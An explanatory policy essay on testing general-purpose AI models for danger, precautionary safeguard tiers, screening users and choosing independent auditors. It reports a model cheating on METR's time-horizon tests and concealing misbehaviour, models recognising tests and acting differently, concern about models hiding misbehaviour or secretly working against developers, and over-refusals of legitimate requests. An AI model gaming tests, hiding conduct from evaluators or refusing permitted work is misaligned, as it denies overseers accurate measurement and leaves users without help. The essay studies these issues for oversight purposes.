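Testing a model directly comes closer to measuring danger, but general-purpose models are hard to test. Someone evaluating a program that predicts loan defaults can check its predictions against past loans whose outcomes are known. A general-purpose model has no single task and no complete list of uses. Wang and Barocas point out that its results also depend on how people prompt it and what further training they give it.

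Capability tests can raise false alarms. High scores on virology questions suggested that AI models might greatly help novices, but the laboratory trial found no significant benefit on the core tasks. Tests can also miss a danger. AISI asked DeepSeek V4-Pro again after its first refusal, and a tester who had stopped at that refusal would have underestimated the model.

Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats sufficient elicitation as a condition for relying on a capability test. But testers can never rule out that a more skilled or patient user would get better performance from the model.

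Scoring can also be uncertain. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by finding hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

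| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a law had placed models with a time horizon above 40 hours in a stricter tier, Sol would have been below the threshold on the first estimate and above it on the other two. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the estimates robust.

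METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR had not confirmed it by independent measurement. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was easier to assess. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

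A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, reported in September 2025 that signs of this recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Testers can count only the cases in which a model shows that it has recognised the test, so the true rate could be higher.

A model's good behaviour is hard to interpret. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. Ruling that out would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release tests do not provide.

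### Treating a model as dangerous until tests rule it out

When tests are uncertain, developers have put a model in the stricter tier if they cannot rule out that it belongs there. OpenAI began treating Astra this way in August 2026, 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating. Anthropic applies its CB-1 safeguards to Mythos 5 for the same reason.

The policy also removes the incentive not to test, because a developer that has not tested a model cannot rule anything out and has to apply the safeguards.

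How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without restrictions, and C the cost of restricting a harmless one. If restrictions prevent the whole loss, they are worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

If H is 99 times C, the developer should restrict any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Among models just above that threshold, about 99 of every 100 restrictions would be false alarms. The rule could still be sensible, just as cargo screening can be worthwhile even when most of its alarms are false.

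The case for restricting a model is weaker if restrictions prevent only part of the loss. Suppose an open-weight model will soon offer the same capability, so restricting the closed model prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. The developer should then restrict the closed model only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 9%. A short lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a reason to be less strict with models that may or may not be dangerous, unless defenders make good use of the time that restrictions give them.

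False alarms also cause harm, as when American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the breach. Precaution can make a tier less informative too. Anthropic already applies CB-1 safeguards to several recent models. If every new model goes into the tier because nobody can rule out danger, the tier will mostly separate new models from old ones.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that regulators with technical knowledge could rapidly exempt companies or systems that a threshold had wrongly caught. This would work best with better tests, because an official who cannot rule out danger has no good basis for an exemption.

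### Screening the people who use a model

Restricting a whole model affects every customer, and nearly all of them are harmless. A developer can affect fewer harmless customers by restricting particular people or requests, and companies combine several methods to do this. This is the closest AI equivalent of the Canadian cargo programme.

**Identity checks** establish who a customer is. They are fairly practical for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, because these companies have a limited number of big customers. Ansari explains that the checks are harder for a service that answers huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts.

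**Monitoring** uses software to read requests and flag suspicious ones, and staff then review some of those. The software has more information than a cargo analyst, who sees only a description of the parcel. But a request for help with a security flaw may look the same whether it comes from an attacker or a hospital technician. Ansari also notes that checking individual requests intrudes on privacy much more than checking training runs.

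**Tiered access** reserves the riskiest functions for verified users, as OpenAI does with its strongest cyber tools. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that companies' safety frameworks and compute laws guide developers' actions as capabilities rise, but include little on who may obtain those capabilities. It proposes using the same thresholds and tests to decide which users get access.

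Companies publish little evidence of how well they distinguish attackers from innocent customers. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a filter for weapons-related requests had increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of ordinary traffic. At that rate, someone who had 500 conversations a year would get about two extra refusals. Neither figure shows how many attackers went unnoticed or how many innocent customers lost their accounts.

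A hypothetical example shows why those missing figures matter. Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in a million is preparing an attack. Over a year, its software flags 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff then review each flagged user, clearing 99% of the innocent ones and mistakenly clearing 10% of the attackers.

| Stage | Attackers | Innocent users | Innocent users per attacker |
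|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | About 1 million |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | About 100,000 | About 1,100 |
| Still suspected after review | 81 | About 1,000 | About 12 |

The workload is manageable, since eight or nine full-time employees could do all the reviews if each takes ten minutes. But closing the account of everyone still suspected would punish about a thousand innocent people, and 19 attackers would remain. A company could reduce the harm to innocent people by asking for an explanation or proof of identity before closing an account, as Transport Canada asks for a packing list before it stops a shipment.

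The result depends heavily on whether the false-alarm rate is measured per user or per conversation. Suppose the software wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 instead of one user in 1,000. If each innocent user has 500 conversations a year and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of them will be flagged at least once, compared with 0.1% under the per-user rate. That is 4.9 million people, or about 54,000 for each attacker the software catches. Companies should therefore report errors per person as well as per request, and look for patterns across conversations before taking serious action.

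AI screening also differs from parcel inspection because attackers can learn from a blocked request, then rephrase it or open another account. A detection rate measured on past attackers may therefore not hold for future ones. This is a reason to keep some details of the screening secret, although an outside examiner still needs to see them.

None of these measures works on someone who runs a downloaded model at home, because no company sees the requests. Ansari rates 20 ways to control models in use and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15. He made the ratings himself, and a second rater gave the same rating for five of the seven methods they checked. Ansari says the methods work only if the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. Further training can remove controls built into a model, though a company that rents out servers can still impose its own.

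Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available without restrictions in less than a year, so user screening can control access to only the newest ones.

### Who should do the sorting

Developers know their models best and can test them at any time, but they lose money if a result delays a release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true, but even a careful company has this conflict of interest.

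Independent auditors have less reason than the developer to favour a release, but they depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, most auditors could only send a model requests and read its answers. They usually had a few days or weeks, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. METR had somewhat better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including the model's raw reasoning, but under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review METR's report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

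On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the assessors can see some of the internal resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. This is considerably more than the usual access to a finished model. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

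The terms still give OpenAI a lot of control over the assessments. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine has a conflict of interest, but it bases these criticisms on terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced.

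Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors and deserves credit for starting. But he agrees that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned seven weeks earlier that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

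The amount of time investigators have on site also matters. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Auditors who compete for a developer's business also have a financial reason to please it, and Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failure at Enron as a warning. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, and that no payment should depend on the findings. These conditions are sensible, but an auditor who receives a fixed fee may still want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues suggest studying alternatives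 in which the money comes from insurers, a public fund or an industry levy.

Government institutes do not depend on developers for repeat business, and a law can give them access that a private auditor has to negotiate. Their main weakness is capacity. Brundage and colleagues say AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. The EU's unit has legal powers but few staff, and AISI, which has more experts, could not have stopped the release of Kimi K3.

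Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed technical rules. If they are right, it would be sensible for the developer to run the first tests and an outside auditor to repeat the most important ones. A government agency would assign the auditor, pay it from a levy on developers and decide what to do when the results were unclear. This would prevent the developer from choosing a lenient auditor or deciding alone that a model with unclear test results was safe.

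The agency would also need to order new tests when a system changed, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. For a model on a company's servers, a bad result could still lead to tighter limits or withdrawal. For an open-weight model, the agency would have to finish testing before publication and allow for what other people might later train the model to do.
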